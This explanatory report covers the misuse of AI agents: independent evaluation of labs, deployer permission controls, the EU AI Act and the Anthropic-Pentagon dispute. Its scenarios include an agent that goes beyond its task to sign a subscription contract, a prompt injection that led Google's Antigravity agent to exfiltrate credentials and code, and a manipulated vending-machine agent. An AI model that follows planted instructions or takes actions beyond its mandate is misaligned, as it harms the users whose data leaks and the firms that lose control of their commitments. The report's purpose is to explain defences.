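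METR had better terms for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove confidential information, but METR could tell readers that material had been removed and whether it mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep back information that could speed up other AI developers. Readers still can't check METR's reasoning, but they know that important evidence is missing.

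Heavy redaction is avoidable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the evaluators stated that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to their conclusions.

These reviews dealt mainly with automated research and with agents that might act against their developers' wishes. The same kind of access could settle several questions about misuse. Evaluators could check whether classifiers run on all of a company's traffic, count how many verified users it has removed for abuse, and look for hidden limits like those in Fable 5. They could do most of this without learning anything that would help an attacker. To check the cryptographic findings, however, they would have to see the dangerous part, and every additional person who knows it makes a leak more likely.

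Evaluators also have to be independent enough to report bad news. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

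He is right that METR is no substitute for a regulator, since it can't stop a release and has no legal right to keep its access. But its disagreement about the warning threshold shows that it can publish findings Anthropic would rather not hear. A law that guaranteed evaluators access would make this easier, because a company could no longer respond to an unwelcome report by ending the arrangement.

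## What an organisation decides when it deploys an agent

The organisation that deploys an agent chooses the agent's tools, data and permissions, so it has to foresee some of the misuse itself. An outside evaluator can study a model without learning what a particular company will connect it to. The same model may summarise meetings at one firm and pay suppliers at another, where it would be much more useful to a thief.

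### Staff, customers and outsiders

Employees are well placed to misuse a company's agent because they already have access to it and often know how the company checks its work. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand cyber security agencies in May 2026, gives an example. A company uses an agent to install security patches and lets it change files almost anywhere. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to patch every device and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, so the company loses its record of network traffic. Security specialists call an agent in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

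Customers usually have less access than staff, but there are more of them. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an experiment in which Claude ran a vending machine at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal. People could easily manipulate its decisions, and it lost more than $1,000, ordered live fish and gave away a PlayStation 5. These losses were small, but a bank whose agent can refund fees could lose more.

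Outsiders can use prompt injection without an account. In another case from the same paper, attackers hid instructions in a website, and Google's Antigravity agent followed them, stealing and sending out a user's credentials and code.

A company can dismiss an employee or close a customer's account, but it may never find out who planted instructions on a web page. Limits on the agent itself help against all three.

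### What an agent can reach and what harm remains

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, suggests measuring a deployment in three ways:

- The **reachable surface** is everything the agent can get at: the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the places it can send things.
- The **effective blast radius** is the harm that is still possible once the security controls are working.
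- The **maximum completed effect** is the most consequential thing the agent can finish before somebody or something else has to make an independent decision.

What an agent can read may differ a lot from what it can do. OpenAI describes an agent that summarises customers' cases and drafts replies, which a person must approve before they go out. The approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the sensitive records. An employee who wanted to know about a neighbour's debts could ask for a summary, read it and never send a reply. To prevent that, the company would have to limit which records the agent can open for each employee.

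An organisation can easily underestimate how much an agent can do before anyone intervenes. Suppose a firm lets its agent pay invoices of up to €5,000 without approval. An agent that processes 100 false invoices overnight can pay out €500,000. If the firm adds a total limit of €20,000, after which a manager has to release more money, the most the agent can pay out without approval falls to €20,000. If the limit instead resets every midnight, the agent can pay out €140,000 in a week without anyone's approval.

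OpenAI also recommends testing permissions in combination. Access to customer records and permission to send email may each be reasonable, but together they allow a leak. An update can change whether a combination is safe, for example if a connector that could only read a database gains the ability to edit it. OpenAI therefore advises companies to keep new abilities switched off until the person responsible has reviewed them.

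### The subscription renewal

OpenAI illustrates the limits of ordinary permissions with the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. It needs the service for its work, so it tries to renew the subscription. The supplier is approved and the price is below the payment limit, so every permission check may pass. But renewing means signing a contract, and nobody asked the agent to do that.

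An employee would probably recognise a new commitment and ask a manager. Conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals. An agent may reason that the renewal helps with its task and go ahead. OpenAI's solution is to tie the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval for anything beyond it. A firm could do this as follows:

1. When the task starts, the agent gets a temporary credential for paying approved invoices.
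2. It tries to pay for the renewal. The payment system looks for an approved invoice, finds none and refuses.
3. The agent asks for approval. The manager sees what the payment would do, such as commit the firm to another 12 months, as well as the supplier's familiar name.
4. If the manager agrees, the agent gets permission for this one payment.

The payment system has to block payments the agent is not allowed to make. OpenAI calls instructions alone a weak defence, and says that a second AI model reviewing the agent's plans should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

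### An employee tries to steal through the agent

In OpenAI's example, neither the agent nor anyone using it has bad intentions, but the same controls can also stop a thief. In an invented example, a firm's agent can pay registered suppliers up to €5,000 per invoice and €10,000 per supplier per month. Daniel, who works in the accounts department and is allowed to submit invoices to the agent, wants to use it for fraud.

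| What Daniel asks the agent to do | What stops him | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Pay a company he has just set up | The agent can't add suppliers, and the payment system rejects anyone who isn't registered | Permission |
| Replace a real supplier's bank account number with his own | A colleague has to approve the change and sees both numbers | Approval |
| Pay a dishonest supplier's false €20,000 invoice in five parts of €4,000 | The third part would exceed the monthly limit, so it goes to a manager | Approval, after €8,000 has gone |
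| Delete the record of these requests | The agent can add to the log but can't change it | Permission |

The approvals work because someone other than Daniel gives them. He would happily click through a confirmation like ChatGPT agent's.

Daniel's better option is to use a friend's cleaning company, which is already a registered supplier. The friend sends a €3,000 invoice every month for cleaning that never takes place. Daniel submits the invoices and the agent pays them, with no limit or approval to stop the payments. He can be caught only through the log, where an auditor might notice that he submitted every one of this supplier's invoices and that nobody else ever confirmed the work.

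The auditor can notice this only if the log includes Daniel's name. If it records only that "the invoice agent" made a payment, his requests look like everyone else's. OpenAI's minimum record includes who started the task, which agent acted, what it did and where, who approved it and what changed as a result. In an example from the Australian guidance, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a purchasing agent and uses the agent's broad powers to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did everything, which delays detection.

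A log usually reveals theft only after some of the money is gone. The firm could prevent the cleaning fraud by having a second employee confirm every service before payment, but then honest staff would have to check hundreds of small invoices. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight. For instance, an impatient employee might paste the firm's invoices into a personal chatbot account.

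Once the firm finds the fraud, it has to both stop the agent's current work and withdraw its credentials. Stopping the work may leave a working login token with another service, and withdrawing the credentials may not stop work already under way.

### Powers that no case needed

Companies often give agents more access than the task requires because their permission systems were designed for people. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that carried out know-your-customer checks for a consumer credit product in the United States. The agents checked documents, retrieved credit records and looked up company policies. The company's access system could give an employee the permissions for a job, but it could not limit an agent to the permissions for one case, so the agents ran on accounts with far broader powers.

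Nobody had abused these permissions when an access review found them, but the reviewers could not match some of them to any job that required them. An ordinary company might have left this on a list of things to tidy up, but in regulated finance it was already a control failure, because the company must be able to show an auditor that an agent could not have exceeded its mandate.

The remedy is least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the permissions its task needs. Guda and colleagues enforce it at a checkpoint between the agents and their tools. The checkpoint looks up whether this agent may use this tool for this purpose, refuses if not, and records the applicant's case number with every call. If a check fails, the case goes to a person. The method fails if any program can call a tool without passing the checkpoint, which Guda and colleagues regard as the main practical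 danger.

Least privilege also doesn't prevent someone from using a permitted tool for an improper purpose, as Guda and colleagues acknowledge, and no checkpoint can remove this limit. An agent that checks credit applicants must be able to retrieve credit records. If an employee opens a false case to look up a former partner, every call is within the agent's mandate. Daniel's cleaning invoices pose the same kind of problem.

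The system finished about four in five cases the same day, whereas cases had typically taken two to three days before. But one of its security requirements shut out honest people. Applicants needed both a working mobile number and a working email address. About one in nine had only one of these, often because they had lost access to an old email account, and could not complete the automated process however creditworthy they were. This evidence comes from one deployment, described by people who helped build it, so other companies may have very different figures.

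### Advice from governments and from developers

The Australian guidance and the Frontier Model Forum's brief appeared within weeks of each other in 2026. Both recommend narrow permissions, closed environments, monitoring and human approval for risky actions, but they differ on how much an organisation should entrust to an agent.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether a repetitive task could be simplified or dropped before automating it. An organisation should give an agent little access at first and extend that access gradually as it learns how the agent behaves.

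The Frontier Model Forum sets no such ceiling. It advises deployers to weigh security against usability, and notes that some users are better able than others to judge the risks of a sensitive task. Its members sell agents, so they have an interest in allowing valuable uses. The government agencies have the opposite incentive, since they will get some of the blame for an attack but little credit when agents speed up routine work.

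Taken literally, the governments' rule would exclude the agents that checked credit applicants, and probably any agent that pays invoices. The governments don't seem to expect everyone to follow it, since their guidance also explains how to handle high-stakes actions, which should require agreement from several agents and approval from a person. The rule is a sensible starting point for an organisation that has never run an agent, but one that can already show who authorised each action and how to stop it has less reason to follow the rule strictly.

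To guard against outsiders, the Forum recommends watching for a combination that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker who plants instructions needs all three to steal data, because the agent must read the instructions, have access to data worth stealing and be able to send it out. One proposal is therefore to forbid any agent from having all three at once.

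Daniel's firm would find this difficult because its agent needs to read invoices from outsiders, see supplier records and send payments. The firm could divide the work between two agents. One would read each invoice and extract only the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. The other would prepare the payment from those three items without seeing the invoice, so instructions hidden in the small print would have no direct way to reach it. Guda and colleagues found that a similar arrangement reduced the danger but did not remove it, because an attacker can still put something misleading in a permitted field. A false account number would get through, and the payment system would have to catch it by comparing it with the register.

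The two documents also differ on human approval. The governments want people to approve important decisions, monitor the agent live and be able to interrupt it. The Forum agrees that oversight is a core safeguard but doubts that people can review the output of many agents working in parallel. It also considers giving an agent permissions for one task and removing them immediately afterwards. This would have prevented most of the excess access in the credit case, but for a daily task somebody would have to grant the same permission every morning.

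Against someone like Daniel, the governments' guidance is more useful, because it includes dishonest insiders among its examples.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this foresight compulsory. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but could result from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. This doesn't require bad intentions, so it could include a teacher carelessly using a tutoring system to mark final exams as well as a student using it to cheat.

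The duties depend on an organisation's role and what the system is for. The Act calls developers "providers". Systems are high-risk if they are safety components of certain regulated products, or if their intended use is in a listed area such as education, justice or creditworthiness assessment.

| Who | Main duties that bear on misuse | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Assess and reduce large-scale risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
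| Developers of high-risk systems | Assess risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse, tell deployers about them and make the system resist tampering | 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the developer's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months | The same dates |

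In June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to apply to the listed uses that August. A bank that deploys an agent to assess borrowers therefore has another year before these duties apply, though other financial rules already do.

An agent that pays invoices probably isn't high-risk, since paying suppliers isn't one of the listed uses. But under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk unless its developer clearly excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant documents. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't be enough if the documents otherwise indicate that those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A deployer can also take on the developer's duties by changing what a system is for. If a bank uses a general office agent to score loan applicants, the law treats the bank as the provider of a high-risk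 system.

*Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act requires too little of deployers. Their main duty concerning misuse is to take technical and organisational measures to follow the instructions for use. Their other duties cover narrow cases, such as the ban on manipulative AI and the duty to disclose deepfakes. Nothing requires a deployer to anticipate new malicious uses of an agent, including attacks in which an outsider hijacks it. The paper calls this light burden worrying because the deployer decides which tools and permissions the agent gets.

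There is a case for the Act's approach. A developer sees attacks on thousands of customers, whereas a small firm may see none until it becomes a victim. Requiring every small firm to predict new kinds of prompt injection would therefore create a lot of paperwork and produce few good predictions. The authors themselves think developers of the underlying models have far more power to prevent misuse.

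A deployer doesn't have to predict an attack to limit the damage. An agent without permission to change bank account numbers can't be tricked into changing them, even by a method nobody has thought of yet. Guda and colleagues interpret the deployer's duty to follow the developer's instructions to mean that a deployer is in breach if its agent has tools the instructions don't provide for, even before anyone attacks. If courts accept that reading, the Act will require more of deployers than *Regulating AI Agents* suggests. What it requires will then depend largely on how specific the instructions are, because "use appropriate permissions" gives deployers almost nothing to follow.

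### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer and a deployer may also disagree about what misuse is, as Anthropic and the Pentagon (now called the US Department of War) did in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since November 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

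Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term. Anthropic refused on the 26th.

The next day, President Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), he wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". In early March the department made a formal determination and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

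#### The two positions

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. On this view, the law already defines misuse, and a supplier should not add to it. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank sympathetic to the administration, argues that a supplier the military depends on creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. A commander who plans an operation around an agent needs to know that it will do the work. Voters also have some control over the government's surveillance policy but none over Anthropic's.

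Anthropic insisted that both uses stay off-limits even where they were legal. Its usage policy also rules out uses for which Anthropic believes Claude isn't ready, and a developer knows more than a customer about how its model fails. Another reason not to equate misuse with illegality is that agents can make a lawful activity far more intrusive by reducing the work it takes. Analysts who may lawfully read a set of records might have time for a few hundred people, while agents could go through the records of everyone in the country.

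A developer can reasonably refuse to sell its product for a purpose it considers dangerous, and a government can reasonably reject the developer's conditions and buy from another supplier. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, limit what verified security firms may offer their own customers. The designation went further than buying elsewhere, because it is meant for suppliers that could expose the military to dangers such as spying or sabotage, and it also restricts other companies that work for the Pentagon. Yet the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an urgent fear of sabotage.

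The government's own advice was also much more cautious than its demand. In May the National Security Agency, which is part of the same department, co-signed the Australian guidance advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The guidance concerns security failures rather than the ethics of war, but autonomous weapons are among the highest-risk uses of an agent.

#### Where the case stands

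Anthropic is fighting two cases because Hegseth made two separate designations under two laws, as the company explained in its brief to the appeals court (Anthropic, 2026).

A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, provisionally blocked that designation in March and set it aside on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper chance to respond beforehand. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

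Anthropic has so far lost in Washington, where the appeals court refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. On 25 September the court ruled two to one against Anthropic. The majority held that the department had ample support for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk, and that Hegseth had stayed within his authority.

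On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives. Anthropic also warned that other American companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in mid-November.

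The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain for now. In April, when the courts had already split in the same way, MeriTalk reported that this meant Anthropic could not get Pentagon contracts but could work with other government agencies, and that defence contractors could use Claude for anything except their Pentagon work.
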